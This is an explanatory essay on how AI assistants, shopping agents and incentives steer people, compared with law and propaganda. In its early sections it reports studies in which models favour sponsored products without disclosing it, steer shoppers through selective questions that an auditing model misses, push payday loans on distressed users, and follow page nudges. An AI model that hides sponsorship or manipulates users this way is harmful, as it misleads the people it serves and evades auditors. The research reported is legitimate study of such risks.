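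Ratings are a rough guide to quality, and some buyers may simply like a well-known brand. But people using ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini spent more even though nobody had told the chatbots to raise spending. Zac and Gal found that Amazon's search favours items that sell well, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which tend to cost more. An assistant's tendencies can therefore lead people to pay more even if its operator has no deal with anyone. The people using AI also found the task harder and trusted the AI less than others trusted search, so the extra spending can't have come from greater trust.

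### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence a choice by deciding which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how this could work even if the assistant says nothing false and its final recommendation is unbiased.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones, with scores out of 10. (Li's example doesn't name the first quality, so sound is a guess.)

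| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| How much the shopper cares | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Weighted by how much the shopper cares about each feature, A scores 7.6 and B scores 5.5, and their prices are close. But the maker of B is a sponsor, so the assistant asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers comfort. B is far more comfortable and the batteries are equal, so the assistant recommends B without giving the shopper a chance to mention sound.

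Li tested this with language models and simulated shoppers in 40 cases. With neutral questions, the shopper ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioning model that the platform benefited from one product, while also telling it to stay helpful, had no effect. The share rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. This instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

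The simulated shoppers had three fixed preferences and answered one question each, whereas a real shopper could interrupt and say that sound matters most. The test is therefore more informative about auditing than about real shoppers. Another AI model read 20 of the biased conversations and judged every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It found the problem only when it also assessed whether the question covered the real trade-off. An auditor who checks only whether the advice fits the conversation would miss this kind of steering.

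### How readily models favour a sponsor

The chatbots in the book experiment had clear instructions to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gentle request is enough. They had 23 models play a travel assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines and suggested giving those airlines priority. Each model could recommend either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

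Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of conversations, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When users asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 90% of the time, usually without disclosing the sponsorship. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

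A model that favours its operator's products isn't obviously failing. The operator is also a customer of the model's developer, and a shop assistant who recommends what the manager wants sold is doing the job. But most shoppers know who employs the shop assistant, while someone booking a flight through an AI assistant can't see the operator's request and may think the advice is impartial.

Maier and colleagues (a different team from the one that corrected the average effect of nudges) repeated the test on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two were older OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had also tested. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of conversations. That figure depends on which AI model grades the replies, and it rose to 71% when a different model graded the same conversations.

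They then added a sentence to the user's request, to see whether users could defend themselves.

| What the user added, in short | Sponsored picks, ten open-weight models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
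| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the effect, whichever model graded the replies. The table may explain only part of this reduction, because the request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction works nearly as well alone. Nobody tested a table without that rule. A clear rule is easier to give for flights, where two tickets for the same route differ mainly in price and time, than for choosing a good novel.

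The operator's instruction in this test was also mild. An operator that wanted to undermine the table could give a firmer instruction or leave the cheaper flight out of the list the assistant receives. The request for a table works when the assistant has all the options and favours one of them.

Harmful products are a harder problem. In a separate test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models named a lender in all 200 conversations, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison table wouldn't help, because a person who needs money urgently can't shop around. They didn't test this, but another reason to expect it is that a table would help the user find the cheapest payday loan, when the best advice might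 be not to take one.

### When the agent makes the choice

Some assistants now go further and pick the product, leaving the person to approve the purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) calls this delegation and gives Amazon's Alexa for Shopping as an example of the trend.

An AI agent that shops for a user can also be steered by the website, whose pages somebody else designed to sell things. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test environment for such agents, reproduces common sales techniques, including rankings that put the platform's preferred products first, add-ons already in the basket and notices that stock is low. The agent can re-sort the list or remove the add-on, just as a person can. These techniques differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a page. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based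 GUI Agents* (2026), agents encounter nudges as a routine part of a task. A filter that blocks attacks would therefore let nudges through.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares 14 AI models with people in a game. The player sees a table of baskets whose contents are hidden, spends points to uncover individual prizes and then picks a basket. Some rounds start by offering one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 99% of the time. In the paper's statistical model of these choices, the default was worth about 2 units for people and 4.6 for GPT-5 Mini.

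Accepting the default was often sensible, because the game made the basket with the most prizes the default. The default raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models did as well or better. Suggestions are a better test of judgement, since the game suggested baskets at random. People accepted 35% of the suggestions that came at the start. Eight models accepted significantly more, and most models earned less than people when suggestions were random. An agent that follows every cue does badly when the cues are unhelpful, but measuring earnings only on helpful pages would not reveal this.

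The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to defaults and suggestions about as much as people did, but they needed time to reason. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. More reasoning lowered both figures, but in the default task a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal level, and a medium level cost over 100 times as much. The operator usually decides how much reasoning to pay for, while a bad choice harms the user. An operator that limits reasoning to save money could therefore leave its agent easy to steer.

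Matching people is also a modest standard, because a default moved people by 37 points. The game is artificial, and the human results come from an earlier study.

### How agents respond to a shop page

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used a more realistic setting, a mock online shop. They had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of products, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product in each pair. The added line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose that product. The effect was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 31 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-5.

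The paper concludes that agents are far more suggestible than people, but only eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did to these added lines, while nine responded less. Some of the lines also contained useful information, such as a two-for-one offer, so responding to them wasn't always a mistake. The difference between agents and people was much clearer for customer ratings. A slightly higher rating had no significant effect on people, but it raised the chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points for 14 of the models and by 81 for o4 Mini.

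A brief description of the user could change these results. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the added lines lost nearly all their effect. The same models followed expert endorsements almost every time when told that the user valued them highly. The models treated a mild preference as a strict rule, so users have a good deal of control but can easily overstate what they want.

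Position and labels also affect which products AI agents choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three AI models a page of eight products in two rows and randomly varied the order, prices, ratings and labels. The table gives the effects in units of the choice model.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
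| Move from the bottom row to the top | +1.22 | +1.05 | +0.34 |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | +1.06 | +0.80 | +1.90 |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, placing a product in the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much, and the effect remained when they received the products as a plain text list with no page layout. The models also made outright mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 bought a more expensive one about 9% of the time.

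A "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. A platform that sells labelled adverts may therefore earn less from agents, unless the advert also buys a better position. But the platform also decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" label, which raised the chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. If the platform gave that label to whichever product earned it the highest commission, the agent could not tell from the page.

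### Pages that suit the machine

Sellers have a reason to adapt once AI agents respond to a page in predictable ways. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a "mecha-nudge" as a change in how a page presents options that systematically influences AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. A shopper who can see the reviews may ignore the phrase, but an agent may act on it. The definition depends on effect, not intention, so a seller who copies a successful rival's wording can create a mecha-nudge by accident.

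To look for mecha-nudges, researchers studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained another model to predict those decisions from the listing's text. A yes-or-no decision that is equally likely to go either way holds one bit of uncertainty. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 removed 0.645 bits of it. Later listings removed 0.143 bits more, or 40% of the uncertainty the earlier listings had left.

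The agent's decisions became easier to predict from the listing text, but it didn't necessarily select more products, because clearer descriptions can make a poor product easier to reject. Human readers' decisions did not become easier to predict. AI-written prose explains little of the increase, since having an AI rewrite the old listings produced only a small part of it. The increase faded during the year after ChatGPT's release and resumed in late 2024, when ChatGPT could search live web pages and sellers would have begun to benefit.

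All this fits with sellers adapting to agents, but the data are observational, and other things about Etsy and its sellers changed over the same years. Allouah and colleagues tested more directly whether such changes can work by having an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to a shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few added more than 20 points.

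### What delegation changes

A person who gets biased advice can still reject it. In the book experiment, 39 of every 100 readers chose an unsponsored book even though the chatbot promoted the sponsored ones. They could compare the five books on the screen, remember a friend's recommendation or dislike a cover. An agent that chooses for the user skips these checks unless the user has asked for them, so the outcome depends on whoever steers the agent.

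Users can still object when asked to approve a purchase, but a finished basket is a default, and people in the game accepted a default 88% of the time. If shoppers approved the agent's choices at that rate, an agent that always picked the sponsored book would sell it to 88 shoppers in 100, compared with 61 through persuasion and about 20 if they chose for themselves. The true rate could be lower for expensive purchases, which people check more carefully, or higher when the user has seen no alternatives. No experiment here has compared persuading shoppers with choosing for them, using the same sponsor and real money.

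Delegation also increases the number of parties who can steer a purchase. Someone who only takes advice mainly has to worry about the assistant's operator, but someone who delegates also depends on how the agent reacts to the shop's ranking, the platform's labels and the seller's wording. Even if the operator is completely loyal to the user, the agent can buy the wrong kettle because the shop displayed it in the top row.

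Agents have some advantages over the people they replace. They can read every listing without getting tired, and they are less likely to choose listings labelled "Sponsored". They also follow stated preferences closely, so a user who asks for "the cheapest one with good reviews" may be better protected from sales techniques than someone who browses the page themselves. But the user has to know what to ask for before seeing the options, whereas someone browsing can work that out while looking.

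Copies of a model also tend to repeat the same mistakes because they respond in much the same way, whereas human shoppers have different habits, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top and substantially changed which products it bought, although the shop was the same. If millions of people delegated their shopping to that model, a seller could suddenly lose much of its trade even though its customers' own preferences hadn't changed.

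## How does steering by incentives compare with control by law?

A government that wants people to drive more slowly usually sets a speed limit. It publishes the rule, checks some drivers and fines those it catches. For a driver who cares only about costs, the law adds an expected cost of p × F to speeding, where p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine. The formula leaves out that many people also obey because they think they should.

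Suppose speeding saves a driver 3 units on a trip and carries a 1% chance of a 200-unit fine. The expected fine is 0.01 × 200 = 2 units, so speeding leaves the driver 1 unit better off, and a driver who weighs only these amounts will speed. Now suppose the driver's insurer has an app that pays 4 units for every trip without speeding. Even if there were no fine, the driver would be 1 unit better off staying within the limit, so the app reverses the choice without a rule or a court.

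| What the driver faces | Advantage of speeding | Trips with speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fine nor payment | +3 | 95% |
| Fine | +1 | 73% |
| Payment from the app | −1 | 27% |
| Both | −3 | 5% |

The evidence suggests that the chance and the size of a penalty are not equivalent, although the formula treats them as interchangeable. In the formula, doubling either would raise the expected cost of speeding to 4 units. A larger fine is cheaper to introduce because it needs no extra police or cameras.

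### Certainty and severity

According to Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, people are deterred mainly by the chance of getting caught. The review singles out five convincing studies of the threat of prison. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no clear drop in offending when young people became old enough for adult courts, which give harsher sentences. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who didn't, but the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

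In the remaining study, a randomised trial with people who hadn't paid court fines, an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful reason to pay. Nagin concludes that lengthening a sentence can deter people if it was short, but adds little if it was already long. The shame of an arrest may matter more than the sentence, since friends and employers can react to the arrest alone.

Speed cameras give a more precise comparison. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) followed more than a million cars in a suburb of Prague and compared those driving just above and just below the speed that triggered a ticket. A ticket reduced the chance of another by 70%, and the share of rides above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%. In the choice model, that fall equals about 0.5 units, roughly six times the average effect of the nudge units' interventions. The ticket's effect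 showed no sign of fading after two years.

The fine rose from about $40 to $85 at a higher speed. The larger fine made no significant difference to later speeding on average, although it had some effect when road conditions made speeding easy. Drivers seem to have learned that the cameras were working but not the details of the penalties. They also didn't know exactly what speed triggered a ticket, and after getting one they mostly slowed to below the legal limit.

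Finland has a much larger jump in fines. Drivers more than 20 kilometres an hour over the limit pay a fine based on their income, with no maximum, and an ice hockey player once had to pay about €120,000. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no sign that drivers kept just below this threshold to avoid the larger fine, even among people with high incomes. But drivers who crossed the threshold, and so were fined €200 more on average, were about 15% less likely to reoffend over the next six months. After a year the difference was no longer statistically significant.

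Kaila suggests that drivers learn the schedule of fines only when they have to pay one. Earlier German research found that drivers did keep just below the speeds at which fines rise, perhaps because the German schedule is stable and the same for everyone. So the size of a penalty can affect behaviour if people know about it. The Finnish and Czech results may also be compatible, because the poorest quarter of Finnish drivers faced an increase of only about €50, close to the increase near Prague, and it hardly affected their reoffending either.

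An app has an advantage here because it can check every trip and tell the driver the result at once. If detection is certain, a penalty of 4 units has the same expected cost as a 400-unit fine with a 1% chance of detection. The smaller, certain penalty may well work better, because people tend to ignore small risks. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) cites an estimate that a risk has little effect on behaviour until it reaches about 30%. The authorities can benefit for a while if people overestimate the risk. In one case, drink-driving fell after a publicised crackdown, then returned to its earlier level as people realised that the police still caught few drivers.

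### Obeying because it is the law

Some people keep to the speed limit on an empty road with no cameras. If breaking the rule feels wrong enough to reduce the payoff from speeding by another 2 units for the driver in the example, driving within the limit becomes the better choice by 1 unit, even if the fine stays the same. Tyler calls the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules "legitimacy", and argues that it influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

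On this view, authorities earn legitimacy mainly by acting fairly. They let people state their case, apply rules consistently, explain their decisions and treat people with respect. People who accept the rules then obey them without constant surveillance and are more willing to report crimes and serve on juries.

It is less certain that fair treatment by police makes people more law-abiding. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, dispute the widely held view that research has shown this. One problem with surveys on this question is that people who already respect the law may both commit fewer offences and judge the police more kindly. Nagin and Telep still think fair treatment is valuable in itself, and see encouraging evidence that it improves people's opinion of the police.

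An operator can't count on much of this sense of duty, since few people feel obliged to do what an insurer's app rewards. When the payments in Calgary stopped, drivers went back to charging at their old times. But an operator can pay people for good behaviour, whereas Tyler says the law is usually "all sticks and no carrots". Workplace studies suggest that rewards influence people more than penalties do. In one, both affected whether employees followed rules, but it was mainly rewards that affected how well they did their jobs.

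### How tax law uses employers and banks

Tax law already relies on intermediaries such as employers and banks, which tell the tax authority what they have paid people, much as an app could report a trip. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how well this reporting prevents evasion among over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom were randomly selected for a thorough audit. Evasion was close to zero for income reported by third parties, but substantial for income people reported themselves.

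The expected-penalty formula explains why. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plumber can save $300 in tax by hiding $1,000 of cash income. If the tax office has a 2% chance of finding it and would then demand the $300 plus a $300 penalty, the expected cost of hiding it is $12. An employee whose employer has reported the same $1,000 is almost certain to be caught, so the expected cost is about $600. Deterring the plumber through a larger penalty alone would require a bill, including the tax, of more than $15,000.

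The experiment randomised the audits but not the kind of income people had, so part of the gap may exist because more honest people prefer salaried jobs. But American evidence shows the same pattern. The GAO, which audits government agencies for the US Congress, reports that how accurately people declare income is closely tied to whether a third party reports it. Self-employed people account for the largest share of the tax lost to individuals understating their income.

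Payment apps could extend third-party reporting to many of these people, because they record each job when the customer pays. The government would still set the tax and the penalty, and the apps' records would make evasion more likely to be detected. This would combine software's near-certain detection with a public rule that people can challenge.

### When a fine makes things worse

An incentive can also weaken the sense of duty that already led people to comply. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, added to their monthly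 bill. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine.

| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled in the childcare centres that introduced a fine, and stayed high after the fine ended. Assuming every child attended five days a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from about 5% to 10% with the fine, then to 11% after it ended. In the choice model, the fine had an effect of roughly 0.8 units toward lateness.

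One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but once lateness had a price, they saw it as a service they could buy. Suppose being late is worth 1 unit to a parent and guilt takes away 4, so being late is 3 units worse than being on time and happens 5% of the time. If a fine worth 0.2 units reduces guilt to 3, being late is only 2.2 units worse, and lateness rises to 10%. If the fine then ends and the guilt doesn't return, lateness rises to 12%. The unit values are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the real ones. With these values, a fine worth more than 1 unit would have reduced lateness, because it would have outweighed the lost guilt.

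The other explanation is fear. The parents' contract had no rule about lateness, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually expel a child. They would have learned from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they would still have known this after the fine ended. The same numbers fit if the 4 units are fear instead of guilt, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

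Later evidence suggests that the result depends on how a fine is designed and introduced. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 leisure centres in 2013. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Most of these features would help preserve either guilt or fear, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects or rule out other causes.

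In survey experiments, people also report that they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they return to their earlier answers once the fine ends. This is a reason not to assume that fines usually backfire, but it doesn't overturn the Haifa result, because imagining a fine may not have the same effect as paying one.

Small rewards can have the same problem as small fines. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people offered no payment per answer. If an app pays a few pennies for safe driving, some drivers may start to treat safety as a badly paid job. That risk is smaller for choices such as when to charge a car, where people probably felt little duty already.

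### What people can see and challenge

A law is public, whereas an operator can keep its incentives private. Journalists, voters and political opponents can read a law and object to it, although publication doesn't guarantee that people know the rule, as the Finnish drivers show. Uber drivers had to request their own data and pool it before researchers could work out how their pay had changed.

Laws also usually apply the same rule to everyone. Even Finland's fines, which vary with income, follow a public formula. Kaila calculates that a fixed increase of about €215 for everybody would prevent as much reoffending as the current income-based increase, which is €52 for the poorest quarter of drivers and €499 for the richest. When an operator tailors its payments to each person, two people can receive different amounts for the same act without knowing it or having any principle to appeal to.

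A driver who disputes a speeding fine can usually take the case to a court that is independent of the police. If an insurer's app mistakes a taxi ride for the customer's own driving and withholds a payment, the customer normally has to complain to the insurer first. They could sue for breach of contract, but few people would over a small sum. However, the operator of an incentive scheme can correct a mistake for everyone overnight, while changing a law may take months or years.

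Rewards and fines also differ in cost. In the driving example, the insurer would pay out about 2,900 units per 1,000 trips if only the app were used. The fine alone would bring in nearly 1,500 units, before the cost of cameras and courts. If everybody kept to the limit, the insurer would owe 4,000 units and the fine would bring in nothing. A threat therefore costs least to carry out when people obey, which is when a reward costs most. The insurer can recover some of its payments through fewer claims, because monitored drivers have fewer accidents.

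Governments don't collect every fine. *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues* (Traxler and Dušek, 2025) found that raising speeding fines by 10% reduced the share of people who paid on time by 1.2 percentage points, though revenue still rose by about 9%. An operator avoids this problem when it deducts a penalty from a balance it already holds.

### Rules that people cannot break

Both the fine and the app let a driver speed and accept the consequences, but a speed limiter prevents speeding. Legal scholars since Lessig have debated how often such built-in restrictions should replace laws.

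Edward Cheng argued in 2006 that governments rely too heavily on commands backed by punishment and should more often change the conditions in which people act. A speed bump slows drivers at any hour without a police officer, spares them fines and criminal records, and gives nobody the power to choose which drivers to stop. Taking tax out of wages works similarly, because the employee never has the money to hide. If a rule is good, preventing violations seems better than punishing a few of the violators afterwards.

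Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, has warned that technology of this kind can bypass people's judgement. When it makes wrongdoing impossible, people can no longer choose to do right. Brownsword does not reject all such technology, and the objection seems weak for a guard on a dangerous machine, since few people regard avoiding injury as a moral achievement. The objection matters more when a rule is controversial or when reasonable people would make exceptions. For example, a driver may need to speed to get an injured passenger to hospital. A police officer or judge can take that into account, but a simple speed limiter can't.

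Disobedience can also help change bad laws. A person on trial can argue that a law is invalid or doesn't apply, and the ruling may protect others. Widespread violations show legislators that a rule has lost public support. If software prevents every violation, there may be no trial and no visible resistance. Software can also enforce more than the law requires. Lessig discussed digital locks that stop people from copying even the short passages that copyright law allows. He also worried that governments could avoid blame by getting private companies to build in restrictions that voters would reject as laws.

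An override would keep some of the benefits of both approaches. A speed limiter could let the driver exceed the limit for a few minutes and record the reason for a person to review later. Many drivers would probably not use the override, just as owners of the thermostats in Ontario rarely turned off the automatic settings. But the drivers most determined to speed would be the most likely to use it, and the records would create a new kind of surveillance.

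Incentives leave drivers more room to disobey than a limiter does, but a wealthy driver can ignore the loss of 4 units on each trip, while a poorer one may be unable to. The app also makes no exception for an emergency unless its operator has provided for one, so a driver who speeds for a good reason may have no chance to explain.

### The law behind private incentives

Private incentives usually depend on law as well. The driver can rely on the insurer's payment because a court would enforce the contract. Property law lets a cycling studio turn away people who haven't paid, which makes a free class worth having. Uber's agreement with drivers bans them from asking passengers what they paid. The state also decides which incentives are legal and sets rules that restrain intermediaries.

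The difference between an incentive and a law is especially small where car insurance is compulsory. A driver who dislikes one insurer's monitoring app can choose another company, but if every affordable policy required monitoring, the only alternatives would be to pay much more, give up driving or break the law. Drivers would then be bound by the app's conditions almost as strongly as by traffic rules, even though no legislature had approved those conditions.

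## How does steering by incentives compare with propaganda?

A city that wants fewer cars in its centre can raise parking charges or run a campaign to convince people that driving there is selfish. The charge can deter someone who sees nothing wrong with driving, while the campaign works only if it changes people's beliefs or loyalties. Organised messaging of this kind is propaganda, whether its content is true, false or selective. In the terms of the first section, propaganda acts on beliefs and tastes, while a payment acts on payoffs.

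An operator can keep raising a payment until almost anyone accepts it. There is a firmer limit on how much messages can sway people, at least those who reason well.

### Persuading a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out this limit for a listener who knows what the speaker wants and draws correct conclusions from evidence. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and so acquits everybody when there is no evidence and convicts the guilty 30% when the evidence is complete.

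The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imperfect investigation. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but has to report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
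| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief that the defendant is guilty | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

No honest investigation can produce more than 60, because a rational listener's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief they started with. Here, 60% of cases at a belief of 50% and 40% at zero average 30%. If a listener starts with belief μ and acts only when that belief reaches t, the rule gives

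largest possible share of cases in which the listener acts = μ / t.

A judge who required 90% certainty would therefore convict at most a third of defendants.

In this example, the judge is right just as often as if he had acquitted everybody, in 70 cases out of 100. But 30 innocent people now go to prison, so a listener's good reasoning doesn't protect the people the listener makes decisions about.

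In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor is not allowed to pay the judge. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0. Without evidence, acquitting is worth 0.7 on average and convicting 0.3. A bribe of slightly over 0.4 per case would therefore buy convictions in all 100 cases, even though the judge would still believe that 70 of the defendants were innocent.

Propagandists rarely have to report results honestly, and a rational listener would learn nothing from a station that praised the government whatever happened. Real audiences only sometimes discount biased sources. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of field evidence, describes a study in which newspaper endorsements influenced voters only when a paper departed from its usual side. In another study, small investors followed "buy" recommendations from analysts whose employers did business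 with the recommended company, while large institutions ignored them.

### How many people a message changes

The review compares messages using the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and weren't already doing what the sender wanted:

persuasion rate = (T − C) / [reach × (1 − C)].

The persuasion rate is (T − C) / (reach × (1 − C)), where T is the share of the targeted group who take the action, C is the share in a comparison group who do, and reach is the extra share of the targeted group who receive the message. If 80% of people vote anyway, 10% get a letter, and the letters raise turnout by 1 percentage point, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%.

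| Message and outcome | Without it | With it | Reach | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep visits urging people to vote, New Haven, 1998 | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Cards by post with the same content | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Fox News on local cable, Republican vote, 2000 | 56.0% | 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Independent television in Russia, opposition vote, 1999 | 16.8% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 10.2% |
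| Doorstep fundraising for a university centre | 0% (assumed) | 10.8% | 36.3% | 29.7% |

(For the two vote shares, DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjust the formula, because a message can also bring out people who wouldn't have voted.)

Fox News changed the vote by less than half a percentage point, mainly because it reached few extra people. Among those it reached, its persuasion rate was close to that of a doorstep visit. A sender who wants to persuade many people therefore needs a large audience as much as a good argument.

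Two studies in the review directly compare messages with prices. For a new yogurt, one extra television advert a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut among households that had never bought it. Among households that had, the advert's effect was a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. In the second study, a South African lender sent loan offers to previous customers. Adding a photo of a woman to the letter raised applications from 8.5% to 9.1%, about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5% would have. Either change corresponds to an effect of about 0.07 in the choice model's units, slightly below the average for nudge units. The photo cost almost nothing, while the lower rate would have reduced the lender's income from every borrower, including those who would have applied anyway.

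### Radio in Germany

The best-known cases of propaganda involve far higher stakes than the yogurt example. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examined German radio. From 1929, it carried political news that favoured the democratic government, which kept the Nazis off the air. The Nazis took control of it after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The study used this change by comparing places with stronger and weaker reception, adjusting for differences such as population, occupations and earlier votes.

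| Election | Political slant of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the government | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis, for five weeks | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The persuasion rates assume that four voters listened for every radio subscription. The lower rate in 1933 doesn't show that the Nazis were worse propagandists, because they had less time and aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win votes for one. By the March election, the Nazis had also arrested Communist leaders and were violently attacking opponents' meetings, so propaganda wasn't their only tool.

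Once the dictatorship was in place, the effect of its broadcasts depended on what listeners already thought. Adena and colleagues measured hostility to Jews by the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after neighbours denounced them, and by the number of open letters to an anti-Semitic newspaper. Radio increased both overall, most strongly in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as towns where people attacked Jews during the Black Death. It reduced both in towns that had a Jewish community in the Middle Ages but no such attacks.

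Such reversals seem rare. In 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group, defined by demographics or earlier attitudes, that moved away from the information it received. The two findings may be compatible, because Germans who heard Nazi broadcasts learned about their government as well as its claims, and some may have concluded that it was worse than they had thought.

### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the Tutsi to be exterminated. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect on the violence by comparing villages that could receive its signal with similar villages that hills shielded from it. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted, about half a million in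 all.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of these participants, or 10%, to the station. Around 6,000 people joined militia violence because their own village had reception, and another 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts influenced a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

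*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, disputes the estimate. Radio reception is a poor measure of who listened, because Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good and worked on hillsides above the valleys. Leaving reception out of the statistical model also barely changed how well it predicted violence.

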